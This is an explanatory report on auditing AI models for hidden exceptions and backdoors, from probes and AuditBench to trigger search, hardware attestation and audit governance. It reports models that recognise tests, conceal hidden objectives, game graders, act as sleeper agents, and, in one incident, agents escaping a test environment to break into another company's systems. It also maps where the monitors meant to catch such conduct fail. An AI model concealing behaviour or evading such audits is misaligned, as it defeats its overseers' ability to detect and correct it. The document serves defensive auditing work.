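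Hacker-Opus had no favoured party, but a tester could find its activation condition with the same method, by running one task with a grader and again without one. The tester would first have to think of varying whether a grader is present. One of the researchers concluded more broadly that auditing a model by its behaviour is becoming very hard, and that auditors will need new techniques, such as examining what happens inside the model.

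## Looking inside the model

When a language model processes a loan application, it turns each token into a long list of numbers. It reworks these lists dozens of times, in steps called layers, before it writes an answer. The numbers are the model's internal activity, and they can contain information that never reaches the answer. For example, a model that detects a test may follow the bank's rules perfectly while its activity still shows that it detected the test.

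To record this activity, a tester needs the model's weights or a laboratory willing to run the test. The tester then has to interpret thousands of unlabelled numbers per token.

### Probes, features and descriptions in words

A probe is a simple classifier that works on internal activity. To build one, a researcher collects examples of two kinds, such as answers where a model cheated and answers where it didn't, and records the activity at one layer for each. Training then finds a weight for every number in the list, so that this sum comes out high for one kind of example and low for the other:

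score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here the h's are the model's activity, and the w's and b are what the probe has learned. The sum takes almost no computing power, so a company can run a probe on every answer its model gives. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is cheating to get a good score. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

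Probes have also done well on sleeper agents, which are models that researchers train to misbehave when a trigger appears. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes detected when such a model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so guessing would give 50 per cent. Some of these probes learned from generic pairs of examples that did not include the trigger. But there was no misbehaviour to detect unless the trigger was present.

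At the bank, an auditor would need examples of favouritism to train a probe for it, but has none. A probe that detects the haulage company's name would be easy to build but of little use, because the name is on the application and a model with no hidden exception will represent it too.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. It is a separate network trained to closely approximate each list of numbers by mixing only a few "features" from a dictionary of perhaps 65,000. People or AI models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. For a loan application, the result might be a list such as "road freight", "debt repayment" and "making an exception". The auditor doesn't have to guess the favoured party beforehand, but must notice which of many features matters, and the labels can be wrong.

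Other tools translate the activity into words. The simplest, the logit lens, converts activity from partway through the model into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. The Jacobian lens also reads out concepts from the middle layers. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey reported a version that discards some of the noise, though they asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

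Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations, which are lists of numbers, in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One writes a description of a list of numbers, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. A closer match earns a higher reward. The researchers used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They confirmed their findings with other methods. This check was important because the training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the numbers, not directly for being true.

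### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If the laboratory still has the model from before fine-tuning, an auditor can ask what changed. Minder and colleagues gave 10,000 random web texts to both versions of a model and recorded the middle layer's activity on the first five tokens. At each of the five positions, they subtracted the earlier model's numbers from the later model's and averaged the result over all the texts:

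average difference = mean of (activity after − activity before)

The texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, so an average difference far from zero meant that the training had left a general bias. The researchers converted the difference into words. They also magnified it and added it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model answered ordinary questions, which exaggerated whatever the training had changed. One model had developed a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, and it wrote about cats when they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

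The tests covered 33 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. An AI agent that saw the differences and could ask both versions five questions identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the differences managed 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. For finer details, the success rates were 30 per cent with the differences and 1 per cent without them.

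These results probably overstate how well the method works, as Minder and colleagues warn. The trace reflects whatever all the fine-tuning examples have in common. It faded when the training data was more varied, and ordinary chat training left little or no trace. All 40,000 of the bank's fine-tuning examples concern loans and only 40 favour the haulage company, so the comparison might well reveal that somebody had trained the model on loans, which the bank already knows. A laboratory that suspects particular examples could fine-tune a second copy without them and compare the two, but 40 examples may not leave a readable difference.

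The earlier version must also be free of the exception, and a signature cannot prove that it is. But it doesn't have to be the most recent earlier version. When Minder and colleagues compared some of their models with versions from before any chat training, the agent did about as well.

An auditor who has no trusted earlier version of a model can compare it with other companies' models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, built a shared dictionary of features from four open models, used it to describe a fifth, and then looked for features in what the dictionary could not describe. They planted hidden objectives in two models, including one about a fictional dessert brand, and the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. They also tried an ordinary sparse autoencoder and a two-model comparison on one of the models, and both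 failed.

The same method also found a group of features in Qwen 2.5 linked to emergency powers and suspending the media during unrest, which nobody had planted for the test. Wu and Che say only that Qwen differs from the other four models in this way. The difference is a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove that someone built in a hidden exception, since models from different companies will differ in many innocent ways.

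| Method | What it takes in | What it reports | Needs a trusted earlier version? | Needs a guess about the favoured party? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activity, and labelled examples to learn from | A score for each answer | No | Yes, or about the kind of misbehaviour |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activity | A list of labelled features | No | No, though a guess makes the list easier to search |
| Description in words | Activity | Words or sentences | No | No |
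| Before-and-after comparison | Activity of two versions on the same texts | Words and exaggerated answers that show what changed | Yes | No |
| Comparison with other models | Activity of the model and several others | Features that the others lack | No | No |

The last column is a little optimistic. The model's internal activity depends on what it is reading, so an auditor who never shows it an application from the haulage company may find no sign of special treatment in any list of features.

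### The 2025 auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring of its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. Four teams who did not know this then tried to find out what was wrong with the model.

Three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* (2025) reports that one of them could not use sparse autoencoder features, but had the training data and could sample from the model however it liked. This team wrote the opening words of a private note and had the model complete it, and the completed note revealed the objective. The team that failed had only the access an ordinary customer would have.

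One team won without sparse autoencoder features, so we can't conclude from the game that auditors need to look inside the model. The losing team couldn't look inside, but it also lacked the training data and the freedom to start the model's answers, and it is unclear which of these would have let it win. The game also involved only one model and four teams.

Afterwards, researchers who knew the answer compared eight techniques and found that analysing the training data and the sparse autoencoder's features worked best. Searching for keywords worked only if the searcher already knew what to look for.

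### AuditBench

A game with human teams is hard to repeat, because people can't forget the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore had an AI agent do the auditing and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations, opposing AI regulation or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Four models shared each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and in each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other not to admit it.

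The agent, which ran on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation. In 12 of the 13 configurations, the agent also had one other tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The researchers ran each combination of model and configuration 16 times, for a total of 11,648 runs.

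| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Kind of tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| One of these three, without the helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | Black-box | 30.9% |
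| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

Text completion drops the usual chat format, user sampling has the model write the user's message, and prefilling supplies the start of the model's answer. None of these helped much until a second AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and ran them all. On its own, the agent often ignored its tool. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it.

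The other white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, a second kind of steering, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activity. The effect of the five white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on those that had learned from documents, but made almost no difference on those that had learned from conversations. Among models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points on those that had learned from documents and 3.8 points on those that had learned from conversations.

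A tool can make an auditor less effective by wasting its time. Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activity while it answers, and here the direction was meant to make the model more honest. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Petri caused a similar problem. With Petri's results, the agent succeeded in 41 of 64 runs on the model that defers to users, up from 17, but in only 37 on the model that strongly favors animal welfare, down from 60.

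Sometimes the agent misread good evidence from a tool. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding, so it missed the cheating. The autoencoder did help with a model that opposed AI regulation, raising the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, but activation oracles raised it to 14 and two of the black-box tools raised it to 15.

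The overall rates are hard to apply to a real audit. Someone at the bank would have to check all ten guesses. Every model in the benchmark also had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none. And Lamerton and Roger, using similar black-box techniques, found nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name, so success may depend heavily on how researchers make the test models. But Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a stronger agent would probably make better use of the white-box tools.

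### The model that favoured Anthropic's researchers

One of the 14 behaviours is very close to a hidden exception. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else.

The basic agent rarely found this, and none of the white-box tools helped. On the two versions with the weaker training against confessing, user sampling with a helper model found it in 15 of 16 runs when the version had learned from documents and in 14 of 16 when it had learned from conversations. On the hardest models in the benchmark, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool raised the average success rate by more than 2.1 points.

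The user sampling tool worked because the model's training had included many Anthropic researchers. When the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent noticed this and ran a matched comparison, asking for feedback while posing as people from different AI laboratories. The model gave unbroken praise only when the agent claimed to be from Anthropic.

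The white-box tools may have failed because of the prompts they were used on. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracles all used the model's activity on the same 50 general questions, such as "What is your goal?" If none of those questions appeared to come from an Anthropic researcher, the activation condition was never met, and the activity may have contained no trace of the exception. The same tools might have done better on a conversation with the favoured party, but an auditor who knew to run that conversation could have read the model's reply instead of using the tools.

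An auditor could try user sampling on the loan assistant by having it write 1,000 loan applications and counting how often each company appears. If 600 of the 40,000 fine-tuning examples concern the haulage company and the model reproduces names about as often as it saw them, the company will appear about 15 times. The bank's biggest honest customers will appear often too, so the count cannot show favouritism. But it might cut a list of 1,200 customers to a few dozen worth testing, and the auditor needs neither the model's weights nor an earlier version of it.

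### From test models to real ones

Almost all this evidence comes from models that researchers altered on purpose, and the way they altered them affects the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace argued in *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026) that researchers usually check only whether a test model has the intended behaviour, and overlook other damage from the training. They examined 80 models from an earlier project, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The models' scores for general chat had fallen to 85.7 per cent of the original model's. Their written reasoning scored 46.7 per cent for naturalness and had become easy to tell from the original's.

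When Wang and colleagues retrained the models more gently, most of this damage disappeared. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second set of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Damaged test models can therefore make a tool look worse than it is. Minder and colleagues' work suggests that narrowly trained models can make a tool look better than it is.

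It isn't clear which error is larger in AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues checked three of their models and found that the models kept 95.4 per cent of the original model's ability to follow instructions, though they sometimes invented facts or went off topic. A mistake in the training data caused a worse fault in an earlier batch, where some models finished their own reply and then wrote the user's next one. The researchers had to retrain them and repeat the experiments.

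A different problem, raised in *Pando* (2026), is that a white-box tool may get credit for what the auditor could have learned by asking the model. The researchers controlled whether each model explained its decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. With truthful explanations, asking did at least as well as any white-box method. When explanations were false or missing, the auditor benefited from a method that measures how strongly each part of an input influenced the decision. This is encouraging for the bank, because an insider's exception is unlikely to come with an honest explanation, and it would be suspicious if the applicant's name strongly influenced the decision.

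*Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether any of these gains carry over to behaviour that nobody planted. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to solving practical problems directly.

Anthropic's team has described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how models work, and now puts more effort into research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so people who monitor only what models write will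 miss more.

Anthropic's monitors for its deployed models already use tools that turn a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, often to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted. But the team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This caution deserves weight because Anthropic has better access to its own models than any outside auditor and good reasons to present its research favourably. An auditor can reasonably use such tools to find leads or check a suspicion, but should not clear a model because the tools found nothing.

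### Searching for a trigger

If an exception depends on a fixed trigger, the auditor can search for that trigger. The largest programme for this kind of search was TrojAI, which IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, started in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when the tester has a set of reference models to compare with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, used by Neural Cleanse, works backwards from a model's behaviour to the input that would cause it. It takes far more computing power than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach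 in the programme, especially as the models grew larger.

The programme's researchers call traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. They also found that models develop "natural" trojans by learning bad shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, so finding a trigger does not show that anyone planted it.

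More recent work suggests that this is too pessimistic about fixed triggers, at least in smaller models. Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack, relies on the fact that models memorise some of their training examples. It extracts such examples, looks for recurring strings, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word matters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

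Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. By the same formula as for clean trials, 1 − 0.05^(1/13), the true rate could be as high as about 21 per cent. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. The scanner was designed mainly for fixed triggers and may miss those that depend on context, so it would be better at detecting an exception that needs a certain reference code than one where the assistant assesses each file.

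An auditor may not need the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds phrases or themes close to a trigger. In one test model, a sleeper agent, the trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top result was a group of phrases such as "you are now deployed", none of which set off the behaviour. Another model's trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character. If it pointed to "road haulage" in the loan assistant, the auditor would have a good idea which customers to test first.

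Another option is to check each decision as the model makes it. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) had text-classifying models give a short reason with each answer. They then measured how much of the reason came from the text. When a trigger has forced the answer, the stated reason often fits the text poorly. With the threshold set to reject about 5 per cent of inputs without a trigger, this worked better than every other method they tried on two models and five datasets. It did less well when the attacker had prepared for it, and it does not reveal the trigger. But it needs no access to the weights, so the bank could run a similar check on the loan assistant's reasons.

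### A theorem about undetectable backdoors

In 2022 Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in practice. Their paper, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considers a customer who pays someone else to train a classifier, such as a model that approves or refuses loans. The trainer returns either an honest model, M, or one with a backdoor, M′. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test T gives almost the same results on both:

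|Pr[T(M) = "clean"] − Pr[T(M′) = "clean"]| ≤ ε(n)

Here n is the length of the secret key that controls the backdoor. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of n. With a long enough key, no practical test can do noticeably better than guessing.

The theorem has a black-box part and a white-box part. The black-box part applies to any classifier when the customer can only submit inputs. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as almost all cryptographers believe. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry something like a valid signature, so a customer who found such an input by searching would in effect have forged a signature.

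In the white-box part, the customer has the weights and the training data and still can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The proof relies on a stronger assumption, that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. It covers only models trained with random Fourier features, a fairly simple method, though the paper gives a similar result for a basic neural network with one hidden layer. Both kinds of model are very different from a large language model.

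The theorem proves only that a sufficiently skilled trainer can build certain backdoors that no efficient test will find. An insider's actual exception may be much cruder, and auditors have found many planted behaviours in language models, including most of those in Minder and colleagues' experiments.

The proof also relies on triggers that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The haulage company's exception takes effect on the company's ordinary applications, which anyone who thinks of the company can write. The theorem would be much more relevant if the exception also required a secret code on the form, because guessing the company would no longer be enough to trigger it.

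Finally, the theorem applies to a customer who examines the model and, in the white-box part, its training data. It does not guarantee that use of the backdoor will go unnoticed. If the haulage company keeps getting loans at 50 per cent of its cash flow, those loans will be in the bank's records, however well the exception is hidden in the weights.

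## What an outside audit can establish, and what to do about a finding

An outside auditor sees only what the bank and the laboratory agree to share or what a regulator can make them share. Two auditors could run good tests on the same loan assistant and reach different conclusions because one had the training records and the other could only log in and use the assistant.

### What each kind of access allows

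| Access | What the auditor can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public use only | Whether the assistant favoured the haulage company in the cases the auditor tried | Whether the cause is the prompt, a customer note or the weights |
| Full prompts and logs | Whether it favoured the company in real decisions, and whether any text or setting explains this | How the model came to behave this way, if no text or setting explains it |
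| Training records | Whether any examples favour the company, and who added them | Whether those examples changed the model's behaviour, and whether the records are complete |
| Weights | Whether the model's internal activity supports the suspicion | Whether the model is clean, if the tools find nothing |

Access does not always come in this order. An auditor might get the weights without the training data, for example.

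Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine an AI assistant at a financial advice firm that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. With high confidence, the model's developer traces the behaviour to bad fine-tuning examples. The firm, which has the logs, can show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. A regulator with only the assistant's answers can show a harmful pattern but can't tell whether the model or its inputs caused it, and the developer has since updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend grading the confidence of each claim in a report this way. They have not tested their method on a collection of real investigations, and they warn that even the developer's tools for tracing behaviour to training data give indications,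 not automatic proof.

The resources an auditor needs most depend on what the audit is testing. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits with different amounts of access, queries and computing power. Extra queries and computing power helped more than deeper access in measuring how differently a model treated two groups, but access to internal activity was decisive for detecting whether a developer had reported a model's answer to a different input. The models in both tasks were small classifiers, so the results may not carry over to large language models. Still, they suggest that an auditor with enough queries can run a good matched comparison without the weights, unless the company might be faking the answers.

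### Which audits assume an honest company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The paper's cost figures are its own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditors take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company tells them |
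| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | That the areas they sample are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | That nobody has found a completely new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

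Auditors at the first two levels therefore assume a broadly honest company. That assumption is reasonable if one engineer added the haulage company's exception alone, because the bank and the laboratory would both want to find it, but it is a poor one if the chief executive ordered the exception. At FTX, Nishad Singh gave the financial auditor false documents, and a level 2 audit could fail in the same way.

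A level 3 audit should uncover most concealment, but it might still miss an exception as small as this one. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a level 3 auditor who confirms that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. Fine-tuning a loan assistant on 40,000 examples takes so little computing power that it could easily fall below that size. A level 4 audit is meant to detect fairly small hidden runs too.

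In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought only level 1 was achievable immediately. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of the year, and thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

Outside investigators have had much less access than the higher levels require. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, this was the only outside investigation. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the researchers' report.

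OpenAI invited Apollo Research to place six evaluators inside the company for four months. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, and the two organisations were still negotiating in early December 2026. An audit report should therefore list what the auditors asked for and didn't get.

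### Proving which model a machine is running

An audit is of little use to customers if they get a different model from the one audited. A signed hash lets the laboratory check its own model file, but an outsider also needs evidence that the laboratory's machines loaded that file.

Hardware attestation can provide evidence that the running system matches the one that was audited. A chip contains a secret key that its manufacturer vouches for. When the machine starts, the hardware measures the software it is loading and signs the measurement with that key. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with one from the audited system. The measurement has to cover the weights and the system prompt as well as the program that runs them.

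In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still described the lack of support for several graphics processors working together as the central limitation. In August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described a system that supports this. The slowdown from the protected mode also seems manageable. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), it is less than 7 per cent for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

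The auditor still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Attackers can sometimes extract secrets from protected hardware by measuring its power use or timing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) noted that NVIDIA did not claim its hardware could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

Like a signature, attestation can't show whether the approved model already has a hidden exception. It can also miss a routing rule that sends the haulage company's applications to a second machine with a more lenient model, because the first machine's report is still correct. To catch this, the bank would need a report from whichever machine answered each request.

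### Detecting a changed model from its answers

If the laboratory offers no attestation, an auditor can look for statistical signs of a change. Before a model writes a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some services report the logarithms of the highest ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent services the single letter "x" over and over and recorded these values for the first token of the reply. The values vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers averaged them over many requests and compared two periods:

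S = average over tokens of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

To judge whether S is too large to be due to chance, the tester pools the results from the two periods, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a value at least as large as S.

On five small models, this method detected a change as slight as one step of fine-tuning, but it was much less reliable at detecting a common, lighter form of fine-tuning. Checking a service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for an established test that compares written answers. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of the providers they had asked about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not reply.

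The method can't distinguish an insider's retraining from a routine software update, or reveal an exception that was already there when monitoring began. Only 23 per cent of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on a large marketplace reported the probabilities.

Other tests need only the text of the answers from the provider. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether a provider secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model. The auditor runs a copy of the advertised model and measures how unlikely that model would be to produce each answer. After adjusting for harmless differences in settings, the auditor counts the answers that are still very unlikely. This requires the advertised model's weights, which the developers of most leading models don't release.

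With 200 requests, API-TAIL wrongly flagged honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When the substitute model answered 10 per cent of requests, the test caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Two older tests caught nothing in the settings where the researchers compared them, although the company adapted those tests itself. In one setting, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and API-TAIL never detected it when it answered 10 per cent of requests, even with 400 requests.

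Both methods normally test the answers that the auditor gets. If only the haulage company's applications go to another model, the answers to the auditor's own requests will look normal. An auditor with the bank's logs and the advertised model's weights could run a text test on the answers in the haulage company's files, all of which the substitute would have written.

### What one test result is worth

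Suppose 1 per cent of models like the loan assistant have a hidden exception, and a test catches half of these exceptions but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, 100 have an exception and 9,900 do not.

| | Test positive | Test clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden exception | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| No hidden exception | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

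Of the 545 models that test positive, 50 have an exception, which is about 9 per cent. Of the 9,455 that test clean, 50 also have one, or about 0.5 per cent. In general, if p is the chance before the test, c the share of exceptions it catches and f its false-alarm rate, the chance after a positive result is:

cp ÷ [cp + f(1 − p)]

A positive audit result makes a hidden exception about nine times as likely as before, but the result is still probably a false alarm. It justifies investigating but is far too weak to justify accusing anyone. A clean result only halves the chance that an exception exists.

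The 1 per cent is an assumption, since nobody knows how common hidden exceptions are. The starting figure should be higher if there is other evidence of one. If an engineer had added 40 examples about the haulage company outside the normal process, an auditor might start at 20 per cent. A positive result would then raise the chance of a hidden exception to about 71 per cent, and a clean one would lower it to almost 12 per cent.

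### Checks with the same blind spot

Running more tests helps a lot if the tests miss exceptions for unrelated reasons. Five such tests, each catching half of the exceptions, would together catch about 97 per cent. If a model passed all five, the chance that it contains an exception would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.04 per cent.

Suppose that none of the five tests includes a borderline application from the haulage company. They all miss the same 50 models, so together they catch only half. The chance that a model has a hidden exception stays at 0.5 per cent or slightly more, however many of the tests it passes. The extra tests can also make the auditor's job harder, because if their false alarms are independent, about 23 per cent of clean models will fail at least one of the five.

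Tests that look very different can share a blind spot, as three of AuditBench's white-box tools did because they relied on the same 50 questions. A model might also pass several kinds of behavioural test because it recognises each one as a test, and two AI graders from one developer may overlook the same favour.

Auditors should therefore write down what would make each check miss a hidden exception, then choose a next check that doesn't have the same weakness. A search of the bank's real decisions complements a matched comparison because the search doesn't depend on the auditor's test cases. At level 4, Brundage and colleagues want several audit teams that don't rely on the same tools, data or suppliers.

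### Responding to a positive result

If the matched comparison shows that the assistant favours the haulage company, the auditor's first job is to preserve the evidence, starting with whatever will disappear soonest. Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank the evidence in an AI system by how long it lasts. Internal activity is lost within moments, and the full text sent to the model is usually lost after each request unless the software logs it. Logs and customer notes last longer but can change, while weights and training data are the most stable.

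At the bank, this means turning off automatic deletion, then copying the logs, prompts, settings and customer notes. The bank should also ask the laboratory to keep the exact model version, since a routine update could replace it overnight. The auditor hashes each copy and records who has handled it. Preserved evidence can be valuable years later, as it was with Wisconsin's stored lottery machines.

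Next, the auditor repeats the test with new applications and new control companies, preferably using a tester who doesn't know which company is under suspicion. With the figures above, a second positive result raises the chance that the exception is real from 9 to about 50 per cent, but only if the two tests' errors are independent. Rerunning the same 60 applications would mostly repeat the same errors.

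The auditor also looks for an innocent cause. The haulage company may have a signed agreement with the bank, or its file may contain a detail that the controls lack. The model may also have picked up the habit by accident, as OpenAI's models did when they started mentioning goblins. Dehghantanha and Homayoun say the explanations an investigator tests should include harmful behaviour by a model that nobody attacked. An accidental exception still needs fixing, but nobody should be dismissed for it.

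While this goes on, only people needed for the investigation should know about it. The group should exclude anyone who could have created the exception. It should still include at least one person from outside the bank's management, or managers could quietly bury the finding.

Once the bank has preserved the evidence, it can restore an earlier version of whatever contains the exception. It should choose a version from well before the first known favour, because the exception may be older than it first appears, as it was at UltimateBet. The bank should also test the older version. In the meantime, loan officers can decide the haulage company's applications themselves. If the exception could cause serious harm, the bank should switch the assistant off at once, even though it may lose some evidence.

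Finally, the bank informs the loan officers who relied on the assistant, any applicants who lost out and the bank's regulator. If the exception is in the weights, the laboratory must also warn other businesses that use the same model. The notice should separate what the investigators know from what they suspect, and it should not imply that the haulage company arranged the favour unless there is evidence that it did.

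### When an executive may be involved

Auditors usually report to the company that hired them. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and letting the company correct factual errors before publication. These steps are fair in an ordinary audit, but they would warn an executive who had ordered a hidden exception.

The contract should name another recipient for the report before the audit starts. An independent director with their own lawyer is a sensible choice, as long as the executive cannot dismiss that director. If the executive controls the board, the report should go straight to a regulator with power over the company, because reporting internally may change nothing, as LedgerX's staff found.

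The contract also has to let the auditor send the report without the company's permission, which may be hard to negotiate. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly supported editorial independence for outside evaluators, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators publish. The companies legitimately fear leaks of trade secrets. One measure under discussion is to have company employees watch the evaluators work, but those employees could also tell an executive what the evaluators had found.

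The companies also choose their evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, but has an interest in the answer as head of a firm that sells AI assessments. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may know about an exception that no auditor would find, but American law protects them unevenly. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), there is no single federal whistleblower law, and most state laws outside New York protect only people who report illegal conduct. An engineer who reports that a bank is defrauding its customers may well be protected, but protection is less clear for one who reports that a chatbot secretly favours its maker, because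 that may not be illegal.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, gives little protection to people who report hidden exceptions. It protects safety disclosures only when they concern risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection.

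A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees who report illegal conduct or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. In June 2026, senators proposed nearly identical rules that would also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The National Whistleblower Center was still campaigning for the Act in mid-October. Even if the Act passes, someone who reports a hidden exception favouring one haulage company would probably have to show that the exception was illegal.

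In New York, workers can report unsafe or illegal AI practices anonymously through the attorney general's website, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Article 87 of the EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act. Workers should get legal advice before reporting, because their protection can depend on who receives the report.

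### What regulators can inspect

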